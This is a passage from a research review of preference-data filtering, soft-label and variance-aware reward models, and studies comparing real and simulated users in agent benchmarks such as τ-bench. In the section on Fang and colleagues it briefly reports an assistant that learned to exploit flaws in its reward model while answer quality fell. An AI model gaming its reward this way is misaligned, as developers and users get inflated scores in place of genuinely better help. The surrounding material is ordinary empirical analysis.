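On three of the datasets, reversing the labels on disputed pairs made the assistant worse than leaving the data uncleaned, which suggests that the original raters had not simply marked the wrong answer. Yeh and Li read 50 of the disputed pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions and a request for product descriptions without any product data. Some of these pairs had correct labels. So the committee was removing unclear requests as well as mistakes, and many unclear requests come from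 people who do not know how to say what they need.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, remove such requests on purpose. They started with 20,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Their method works as follows:

1. The assistant writes 64 answers to each message.
2. A reward model scores the answers, and the best and worst form a pair.
3. The message stays in the training set only if the worst answer scores above the median for worst answers, is longer than the median, and is closer to the best answer than is typical.

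The filter is based on the idea that an unclear message makes the assistant guess, so its answers vary widely and some are poor. The filter removed 77% of the 20,000 messages, and Llama 3.1-8B did better when trained on the remaining 4,538 than on the full set. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 48.4% to 57.8%, and its scores rose from 37.9 to 43.1 on Arena-Hard and from 41.5 to 45.6 on WildBench.

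These are large gains, but only about 27% of the discarded messages were low quality, based on ratings by two language models. The models rated 22.9% of the original messages as low quality, compared with 8.9% of those that remained. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that messages with widely varying answers are not necessarily poor, and that many are technical questions that lack detail. In a real conversation, the user could supply that detail in the next message, but the experiment used only first messages, so an assistant trained this way gets no practice at asking for it.

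### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Other filters keep pairs in which one answer is clearly better. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues call a pair easy if its answers differ greatly in reward. They found that training on easy pairs consistently gave better results than training on hard ones, especially for smaller models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute.

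To isolate the effect of difficulty, the study assumed an "oracle" reward model that gives the true value of every answer, though the advantage persisted with added noise. Because every answer has a single true value, a hard pair here is one whose answers are almost equally good, and it cannot be one where half of the people strongly prefer each answer. The study is therefore good evidence about answers that are hard to tell apart, but has little bearing on pairs that people disagree about.

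Keeping only easy pairs helps partly because it removes labeling errors. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that excluding difficult examples helped across four models and two datasets, while presenting easy examples before difficult ones made little further difference. Difficult examples did more harm in the dataset known to contain wrong labels.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on human preferences, used it to find the pairs with the largest differences in reward, and trained a new reward model on only those pairs. GPT-4 judged that an assistant based on Llama-2-7B beat the test set's preferred answers in 89.8% of comparisons when trained using the top 60% of pairs, up from 80.1% with all of them. Performance fell when they kept less than about half of the data,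 which they attribute to the reward model learning a "relatively simplified preference".

Their reward models also behaved much as the earlier calculation about unanimous raters predicts. With stricter filtering, their test accuracy hardly changed, but their average confidence rose. Lin and colleagues call this confidence "calibrated accuracy" and treat the rise as an improvement. The rise could equally mean that the models had learned larger differences in reward without getting better at identifying the preferred answer.

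Some methods favor hard pairs instead. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps only 10% of pairs, those to which the assistant does not yet give clearly different scores. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that a pair can be easy for a reward model but hard for the assistant in training, which explains much of the apparent conflict. They subtract the assistant's margin between the two answers from the reward model's and keep the pairs with the largest result. In these pairs, the reward model scores one answer clearly higher, but the assistant has not learned to do so yet. In their comparison, this worked better than using either margin alone. It still excludes pairs that the reward model scores closely, and some of those may be close because people disagree.

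The filter in *R.I.P.* also selects for small gaps, but for a different reason. It compares the best and worst of 64 answers to one message, so the gap measures how much the assistant's answers vary.

### Could the tests have shown a loss?

These experiments show that removing contested or unclear data can raise a score. The contents of the tests determine whether the experiments could also detect any harm from removing it.

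RewardBench is a popular test of reward models. Yeh and Li note that its creators took pairs from existing preference datasets and removed incorrect labels by hand. This makes sense for a test of correctness, but a reward model can't raise its score by recognizing that people disagree. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* uses RewardBench to score its reward models. Yeh and Li used the RewardBench leaderboard to choose their committee, so they relied on models that do well on a cleaned test to select which training pairs to remove. Their final scores came from another reward model and from GPT-4o. They checked GPT-4o against people on only 50 examples, and they point out that without verified labels nobody can tell how many good pairs the cleaning discarded.

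WildBench draws its prompts from real users, and some are divisive, but an AI judge can remove the disagreement when it scores the answers. *Diverging Preferences* examined the 50 WildBench prompts that its model rated most divisive. Eight were too vague to have one clear interpretation. In six of these, an assistant asked the user to clarify, and the judge marked it as the loser in five. This sample is tiny, but a broader test had a similar result. On a set of vague prompts, an AI judge gave an average of 6.94 out of 10 to answers that asked for clarification, and 8.48 to answers that covered several interpretations.

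The judging instructions from Arena-Hard have a similar effect. An AI judge using them named a winner in 73.8% of pairs on which people's preferences conflicted and in 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. So the three benchmarks that *R.I.P.* used may measure answers to clear requests well, but at least two are poor tests of whether the assistant became worse at helping people with unclear requests.

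*Diverging Preferences* recommends removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, because the judge unfairly penalizes assistants for asking questions or refusing. This would make the scores fairer, but the benchmark would no longer measure how assistants handle such prompts, so that would need a separate test.

### Why raters disagree

The same paper offers the most direct evidence that disagreement is more than noise. Besides the conflicts in MultiPref described earlier, it found conflicting preferences in 24% of pairs in the full version of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair:

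| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

One prompt was about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, so people would understandably disagree about which was better. Even when an answer contains errors, disagreement does not imply careless rating, since people can reasonably differ about how much a small mistake matters.

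The researchers inferred these causes from the prompts and answers, without asking the raters. Their classifications agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6. They also had no repeated ratings, so they could not check whether someone who chose the short answer about the necklace would choose it again the next day.

Standard reward models largely fail to distinguish these conflicts from agreement. In one test on HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined ratings scored the preferred answer an average of 1.57 points higher than the alternative where people agreed, and 1.34 points higher where they strongly disagreed. Training an assistant on these scores would push it almost as hard towards one side of a dispute as towards an answer everybody prefers.

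Yeh and Li used a version of HelpSteer2 with about 10,000 pairs, as did Yu and colleagues. This appears to be the public release, which had already passed the agreement filter described earlier, so their results would show the effect of a second filter.

### What soft labels keep

A simple alternative to discarding disagreement is to train on it. Suppose ten people compare two pairs of answers. In the first pair, answer B contains an obvious error and all ten prefer A. In the second, A is short and B is detailed, and seven prefer A. The majority label for both pairs is "A is better". A *soft label* is the share of people who chose A, which is 1.0 for the first pair and 0.7 for the second.

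If $c$ is the label and $d$ is the difference in reward between A and B, the usual training loss is

$$-\bigl[c\log\sigma(d)+(1-c)\log(1-\sigma(d))\bigr],\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} .$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(d)=c$. With the soft label of 0.7, that happens at $d=\log(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$. With the majority label, $c=1$ and the loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, so training on that pair keeps pushing the model to be more certain. The soft label keeps the question in the data and still counts the three people who wanted more detail.

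*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels because models already output probabilities, so researchers don't need to reduce people's answers to a single choice before training. But *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) found that with few ratings per item, soft labels matched the spread of people's answers only slightly better than hard labels did.

Even with soft labels, if each answer has only one reward, a small difference between two rewards can mean that nobody cares much which answer they get, or that two groups care a great deal and want opposite things. In *Diverging Preferences*, training on every individual rating instead of a combined label did not help standard reward models identify divisive pairs, and they did slightly worse than chance on HelpSteer2, with an AUROC of 0.489. *Diverging Preferences* also trained models to predict a range of rewards for each answer.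 The best reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, and on MultiPref one reached 0.615 while predicting people's choices as accurately as a standard model. These scores are far from reliable detection, but they show that the disagreement has patterns a model can learn.

### Reward models that predict a spread of opinion

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each answer an average reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

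$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The problem is that doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine how large the spread is.

They solve this with two "anchors", a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and half of people would rate an answer above 1. If 84% would rate it above 0, its average rating is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If only 69% would, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. In practice, an AI judge or another reward model decided whether each answer passed the thresholds.

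The comparison between soft and majority labels is especially useful here, because the team used two different tests. RewardBench has cleaned labels, while PPE-P is based on people's votes between chatbot answers. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. These results are for reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B:

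| Training data and method | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| MultiPref, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, spread with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3, majority labels | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| HelpSteer3, soft labels | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, spread with anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% | 0.246 |

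With MultiPref, models trained on majority labels score better on RewardBench than models trained on soft labels, but worse on people's votes. With HelpSteer3, soft labels give better results on both tests. On people's votes, the probabilities from models trained on majority labels were worse than always predicting 50%, as one would expect if the models had learned to be too certain.

The anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench considerably, but they also gave the model an AI judge's assessment of every answer. Some of the gain may come from that assessment rather than from representing disagreement. When trained on MultiPref, the version with anchors did slightly worse on people's votes than plain soft labels did.

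Fang and colleagues also used their reward models to improve an assistant. When the assistant wrote several answers and the reward model picked the best, reward models trained on soft and majority labels performed about equally well. When they trained the assistant on the rewards, the assistant trained with the majority-label model soon learned to exploit flaws in the reward, and the quality of its answers declined. Inflated differences in reward, as in the earlier calculation, could produce this pattern. They measured quality with another reward model, so the experiment does not show which assistant people would have preferred.

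A model that predicts where people disagree can still be used to favor the majority. The best results came from penalizing answers with a large spread, which makes the assistant avoid divisive answers, including those some users would like most.

### Separating noise from real differences

Most preference datasets have one rating per person per item, so they cannot distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistency in each rater's choices. If 70% of ratings favor A, 30% of people may always prefer B, or everyone may pick B 30% of the time, more or less at random. In both cases, the soft label is 0.7 and two randomly chosen people will agree 58% of the time.

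Asking each person twice separates the two. In the first case, everyone repeats their choice. In the second, people agree with their earlier selves only 58% of the time, no more often than they agree with strangers. More generally, if person $i$ chooses A with probability $p_i$, and the two choices are independent, then

$$\text{agreement with oneself}-\text{agreement with others}=2\,\operatorname{Var}(p_i).$$

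The difference between the two rates therefore measures how much people really differ.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people do not just remember their first answer. They estimate that this would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15–20 repeated items to judge an individual rater. They also suggest an "unsure" option, so that people without a preference do not have to make one up.

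A small sample of repeated ratings can show how much of a dataset's disagreement is real without resolving any single pair. This would take far fewer ratings than settling every disputed item. Lin and colleagues calculate that it takes about 97 ratings to estimate one evenly split preference to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

If someone picks A in the first week and B in the second, researchers cannot tell from those two ratings whether the person changed their mind or answered carelessly. A third rating helps, because someone who changed their mind should choose B again, while careless answers will keep varying.

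Raters can also be consistent while answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may apply that meaning every time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing some raters about how they understood the criteria.

If raters judged the same items twice, developers could compare the two kinds of filter. They could train one reward model without the answers that people changed when asked again, and another without the items on which different people disagreed, removing the same amount of data each time. They could then test both models on preferences that new raters had expressed twice, including minority preferences.

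## Studies that compare real people with cooperative simulated users

The most direct way to test a success filter would be to score an assistant on all its users, then on only those it served successfully. Researchers have come closest by running the same test with real people and simulated users.

Customers played by language models rarely misread their own order details, lose patience or refuse to explain themselves. Tests with these simulated users therefore lack confused and uncooperative people, much as data filtered for success do, even though no such filter was applied. The difference between an assistant's scores with real people and with simulated users gives some idea of how leaving out confused and uncooperative people changes a score. The estimate is rough, because simulated users also differ from people in style and in how well they follow instructions.

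### The same tasks with 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, paid 451 people to replace the simulated customer in τ-bench. They used 165 retail and airline tasks, with three conversations per task. Each participant read the customer's goal and details in a side panel, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and ended the conversation when they thought the task was finished. The team then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

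The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable. That 14-point gap is the largest among many simulators, so the typical gap is smaller. But chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap, because the standard error on the human figure is only about 2 points.

Four simulators were models fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. One was UserLM-8B, which Naous and colleagues trained on the users' side of real chatbot conversations. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' trouble following complex instructions, not to realism. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. A simulator can therefore make a test harder without making it more like real use.

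The team also filtered the human conversations, keeping only those in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played their role and answered a survey well enough. One criterion was whether participants had made up facts that were not in their instructions, such as a user ID. This excludes people who are not trying, but it could also exclude someone who gets an order number wrong. One of the researchers labeled 51 conversations by hand and considered 40 of them good, but GPT-5 rejected 6 of those 40. If the rejected conversations were harder for the agent, its success rate with all participants would be below 63.6%.

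### How simulated customers make the task easier

The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o in the role of the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave a name and postcode in a three-word fragment, and later could not say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the customer, it gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three turns.

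In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologized, asked for help finding the right reservation, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one.

GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, but often only in its tone. When it played a customer exchanging luggage, for example, it joked about being cursed with bad luck while offering the agent another email address to try. A person who is really confused may sound sure and give the wrong address, so word counts cannot show how many confused users a test contains. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their counts of frustration and changes of approach cover all messages, not just those that follow a mistake by the agent.

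One study scores how closely a simulator resembles people from 0 to 100, combining behavior, task outcomes and survey answers. People compared with other people score 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

### What paid role-play leaves out

In some respects, the study probably understates how difficult real users are. The participants were not returning anything they owned. They had their goals in front of them and no reason to change their minds, so they could be confused about the instructions but not about what they wanted. Payment may also have kept them in conversations that a real customer would have abandoned.

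The study may overstate the gap in other respects. People know their own names and recent purchases better than an invented customer's details, and they would probably take more care if a real refund were at stake. All participants lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. It's hard to say whether the gap would be larger or smaller with real customers.

### When the success label and the customer disagree

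After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task. Their answers often contradicted τ-bench's automatic score, which depends on whether the database matches the planned final state. Participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the runs that τ-bench scored as successes.

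Suppose a developer applied a success filter based on this score to the 495 human conversations:

| | Number of conversations | Share that people judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | about 315 | 67% |
| Discarded | about 180 | 70.6% |

The filter would discard about 127 conversations that customers considered successful and keep about 104 that they did not. It would be no better than random choice at picking out the conversations customers consider successful.

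However, customers sometimes misjudged whether the agent had succeeded. A customer who asks for a refund that the company's policy forbids may report that the task failed, even though the agent acted correctly. τ-bench scored 81% of such cases as successes, and they are good demonstrations for training. Customers also cannot see the database, so they may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order. The automatic score can also be wrong, because it fails an agent that solves the problem in a way the benchmark's designers did not plan, and an earlier audit found errors in some of the tasks.

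This mismatch limits what Russo's theorem can guarantee for a filter built on such a label, because the filter's criterion for success appears barely related to the customers' own. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the theorem concerns different actions in the same situation, while these figures compare whole conversations. A label that barely predicts which conversations pleased customers might still favor the better of two replies to the same message.

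Prabhakar and colleagues' pipeline filters training conversations with nearly the same checks that τ-bench uses for scoring. A model trained this way could score higher on τ-bench even if customers noticed no difference. The checks probably label the pipeline's simulated conversations more accurately than they would label a company's own logs, because real customers are more likely than simulated ones to settle for an outcome outside the script.

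Asking a language model to fill in the survey would not solve the problem. Compared with participants, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like and reported more willingness to use it again, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

### Which people the simulators miss

The size of the error also depends on which people are compared with the simulator. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose the tasks, they ran each candidate five times with a simulated customer and picked three at each of six levels of difficulty, from never solved to always solved. The average success rate with the simulator was therefore 50% by design.

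The rate was 45.2% with US participants. It was 50.6% among white speakers of Standard American English, which almost exactly matched the simulator's average. Among Black speakers of African American Vernacular English it was 39.4%, more than 10 points below the simulator's average. The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%, although the 33.4% comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

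At these rates, a success filter could underrepresent a group without any rule that mentions it. If a developer collected equal numbers of conversations from the two groups and kept only the successful ones, the share from speakers of African American Vernacular English would fall from 50% to 44%. Among people aged 55 and over, it would fall to 39%.

Simulated users made some tasks look easier and others harder. The agent failed the hardest tasks in all five simulated runs but solved them 30.8% of the time with US participants. On tasks it solved in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of participants. Some of this difference is probably regression to the mean. A task that the agent failed five times partly through bad luck would look easier in any new set of runs, including runs with the same simulator.

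The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and decided who was responsible:

| Failed conversations with | User responsible | Agent responsible | Both responsible | Another cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.2% | 24.5% | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Simulated users | 40.0% | 48.9% | 2.2% | 8.9% |

A developer who saw only the simulated failures would mostly try to make the agent carry out requests more accurately. When the users were real people, most failures involved a user who had misunderstood the instructions or only partly followed them. A better agent might prevent some of these failures by checking what the user meant, but only if its developer knows they happen.

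The success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. The same agent, tested on all 115 retail tasks, had a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

### Making simulated users more difficult

Telling a simulator to be less cooperative can make it a worse substitute for people. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration when the agent made mistakes. On 50 tasks, the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, measured across levels of difficulty, grew from 18 points to 29. Polite expressions fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became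 rarer despite the instruction to show frustration.

More elaborate methods have a similar problem. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused 483 of the human conversations, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. They compared several ways of making simulators more human-like, including their own, which learns from recorded conversations and gives the simulator matching instructions. The table gives the difference between the agent's success rates with each simulator and with people. Each method imitated the participants in the original conversations, except PPol, which worked from the tasks alone.

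| Model playing the customer | No added persona | PPol | RealUserSim | Their own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 45 | 43 | 35 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 points | 22 | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 34 | 32 | 12 |

PPol, which generates varied and realistic personas, scored highest for natural behavior with Gemini, partly because its designers optimized it for the features this score measures. But it predicted the agent's success less accurately than Gemini did without a persona. UserLM also behaved fairly naturally, but missed the human success rate by 39 points. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore recommend checking outcomes directly instead of assuming that a human-like simulator gives accurate scores. Their own method gave the most accurate scores with Gemini but increased Llama's error.

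Comparing several kinds of user on the same tasks shows which difficulties matter. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 assistants on 806 tasks in six areas, including customer service, health and finance. Its simulated users had private instructions to behave in particular ways, such as being guarded or skeptical, while a neutral user had the same facts but no such instructions.

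In customer service, the average success rate of 14 assistants was 72.5% with neutral customers, but fell to 65.3% with customers who gave up early and 65.1% with customers who wanted to know the reason for a decision. These drops are probably larger than in ordinary customer service, because the team chose cases and personas in which the customer's behavior was likely to matter.

The success rate was almost unchanged, at 73.2%, when customers doubted their own memory. But these customers also wanted the assistant to check a fact against the company's records, and assistants scored only 37.1 out of 100 for meeting that request. A benchmark that records only task completion would not show this problem.

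### What assistants learn from cooperative users

The studies so far concern scores. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of also training assistants with cooperative simulated users. They trained copies of the same small assistant by reinforcement learning, with AI judges scoring its conversations, and varied only the simulator. One simulator was a language model prompted to act as a user. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on messages that real users had written in WildChat, much as Naous and colleagues had trained UserLM.

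In the main human test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement for at least five turns. At each turn they chose which of two assistants' answers they preferred. The table also gives results on WildBench, where AI judges compared different answers to real users' requests.

| Comparison | People preferred the first | First won on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
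| Trained with role-playing simulator vs. original assistant | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. original assistant | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained with fine-tuned vs. role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 63.9% |

People thus saw no improvement after training with the role-playing simulator. A test with that simulator would have shown a large one, since the assistant's average score from the judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 on this test, so the test with cooperative users barely showed the difference that people noticed between the two assistants. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user instead, they scored 72.9 and 82.5, respectively.

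Suh and colleagues also gave the role-playing simulator random personas, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers. On WildBench, the resulting assistant was better than the one trained with plain role-play, but it lost to the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator in 58.5% of comparisons. Fine-tuning a larger model on real users' messages gave a significant gain, but using a larger model for role-play did not.

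This is good evidence that training with unrealistic users wastes effort, but it does not isolate the effect of confused users, because real messages also differ from simulated ones in subject and style. The WildBench results may favor the fine-tuned simulator because its training data came from the same source, though the human study does not have that problem. The benefits were largest for creative writing and editing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

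This simulator's success is consistent with UserLM's poor results on τ-bench. WildChat users have their own goals, so a model trained on their messages is not trained to follow a page of instructions about someone else's order.

### Whether the ranking of assistants changes

The human studies based on τ-bench each used a single agent, so they cannot show whether cooperative users change which assistant scores higher. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared two models, GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. The models first answered the questions on their own, and then people answered them with help from one of the models. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer.

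Ordinary benchmarks of this kind have no user and give the model the full question and all the answer options, whereas people in the study often left some of that out. When the models worked alone and could answer freely, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. With people involved, the gap was 9 points, or 5 if participants had first tried the question themselves. People made GPT-4o less accurate in mathematics by giving it less complete information, and they caught some of Llama's mistakes.

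A model's accuracy alone also poorly predicted which questions people would get right with its help. The correlation was about 0.45, but would have been around 0.9 if people's involvement had made no difference. When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a user simulator on some of the human conversations, its correlation with people's results on new questions rose by more than 20 points. These participants had an unusually clear goal because the question was on their screen. People who first have to work out what they are asking might change the results more.

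*PersonaChatBench* tests more assistants on health tasks, though only with simulated patients. The score measures how many of the relevant questions about a case the assistant covered. All 20 assistants scored higher with informed patients who volunteered information than with private, hurried patients who knew little about medicine, by an average of 7.1 points on the same cases.

This difference changed the order of the assistants because it didn't affect them all equally. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.1 with neutral patients, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 58.8, but with the private, hurried patients it scored 52.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 55.7. This is the same kind of reversal as in the invented example of assistants X and Y. A clinic whose patients were mostly guarded would do better with GPT-5.5, but a benchmark with only cooperative patients would rank GPT-5.6 Sol first.

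The ranking nevertheless stayed mostly the same. The published scores with neutral patients and with private, hurried patients have a rank correlation of about 0.93, excluding Claude Opus 5.5, for which the supporting models varied between conditions. The weakest assistants were the same with both kinds of patient, and most changes in rank were among assistants with similar scores.

### A filter that barely changed the scores

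*PersonaChatBench* also reports evidence that filtering conversations can be harmless. A language model flagged simulated users that invented facts, gave away answers or contradicted their assigned personalities. In finance, keeping only valid conversations changed the assistants' task scores by between −0.2 and +0.4 points. The rankings before and after filtering had a correlation of at least 0.996. In mathematics, the average scores changed by less than 0.1.

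One reason is that the filter removed very little. If a filter removes a fraction $f$ of conversations, the average score changes by

$$f\times(\text{average of those kept}-\text{average of those removed}).$$

The finance filter removed 4.9% of conversations. Even if those had scored 20 points lower than the rest, removing them would have raised the average by only about 1 point. In mathematics, the auditor accepted more than 99% of conversations. A success filter would remove 36% of Zhou and colleagues' human conversations.

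The reasons for removal also had little to do with the assistant's performance. In finance, the auditor rejected 21.9% of conversations with "careful learners", who are new to the subject, compared with 1.5% of those with neutral clients. In 336 of the 376 rejected careful-learner conversations, the only problem was the opening question, which experts had often written in technical language that a beginner would not use. The filter disproportionately removed conversations with beginners, but this hardly mattered because the assistants scored almost the same with them (43.9) as with neutral clients (43.6).

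More demanding clients can even raise an assistant's score. Assistants scored an average of 2 points higher with the finance personas than with neutral clients, mainly because the conversations were longer. Neutral clients left after the first reply 60% of the time, while the personas usually asked more questions, which gave the assistant more chances to mention points on the grading list. Removing persistent clients from this benchmark would make the assistants look slightly worse.

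These results are reassuring about filters that check whether a simulated user followed its instructions. They provide much less evidence about success and completion filters, because the audit did not reject clients for being dissatisfied or leaving early if this fitted their character and the conversation.

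## Records of real use: unreported failures, dropout and changing preferences

People often leave a conversation with an assistant without explaining why. Company logs therefore contain many conversations that ended without a complaint, and a filter that counts these as successes will keep the failures among them. The logs also contain no later conversations from people who stopped using the assistant.

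### Failures that users did not report

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated how often users don't mention a failure. They sampled 100,000 English conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations that Yu and colleagues filtered. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Three language models tagged each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then classified whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted, using only a summary of the tags.

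By this measure, 62,557 conversations (63%) had some kind of failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12% the user reacted, and in the remaining 9% the user reacted to some problems but missed others. The three most common types of unreported failure each outnumbered the failures to which users clearly reacted:

- In a *walkaway*, the conversation ends with the user's problem unsolved, and the user does not say so.
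- In a *silent mismatch*, the chatbot answers a different question from the one the user meant, but the answer is plausible enough that nobody points this out.
- In a *confidence trap*, the chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it.

Less common types of failure include conversations that drift off the subject, loop, contradict an earlier answer or only partly recover from a mistake. Confused users probably experience more silent mismatches than other users, because someone who is unsure what to ask for is less likely to notice an answer to a different question.

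The 79% is high partly because users sent only one message in 63% of the conversations, so they had no second message in which to complain. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were unreported. These figures imply that more than half of all the failures occurred in one-message conversations.

To test whether better models would fail less often, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the one-message conversations to four newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to answer when it should have asked for clarification (21.7% of cases, down from 39.5%), but more likely to give people more than they had asked for (27.9%, up from 17.2%).

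Potts and Sudhof also report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The rerun cannot really test this, because the people who wrote the messages never saw the new answers. The rerun is better evidence of answer quality, although Opus 4.6 graded some of its own answers.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

A satisfied user may also leave without replying, so labeling a conversation as a walkaway requires judging from the text whether the problem was solved. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the full conversations, they agreed about walkaways only 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16. Agreement rose to 91%, and kappa to 0.81, when both used the same summary of tags. This increase is weak evidence of accuracy, since two judges who read the same summary will tend to agree even if the summary is wrong.

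A more cautious approach is to draw no conclusion from silence. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes an assistant that learns from users' reactions but treats silence, hedging and moving on without comment as no clear verdict. This avoids training on guesses, but the assistant learns only from people who react clearly.

AI judges can also miss failures that did bother the user. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models on real conversations from a popular Chinese assistant, half showing signs of a positive user reaction and half showing signs of a negative one. All 26 models were too positive. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized 89.1% of the good answers but only 61.5% of the bad ones, so a success filter using its verdicts would keep 38.5% of the bad answers. The researchers suggest that users often disliked an answer for being long-winded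 or insensitive, and that models are better at spotting factual errors.

Judges can therefore err in both directions, so the true failure rate in WildChat could be higher or lower than 63%. Asking users would help, but very few volunteer an opinion.

### Who presses the feedback buttons

In 40,000 sessions with the same Chinese assistant, Hong and colleagues counted these signs of dissatisfaction:

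| Sign | Number |
|---|---|
| User repeated the request | 10,337 |
| User rephrased the request | 4,773 |
| User replied too quickly to have read the answer | 756 |
| User complained in words | 199 |
| User dismissed the answer | 187 |
| User pressed the dislike button | 65 |

The first row probably overstates dissatisfaction, because some people who repeat a request are satisfied and want another version. Even so, the dislike button recorded very little of the dissatisfaction. In a separate sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83% of the conversations ended right after a poor reply to the complaint.

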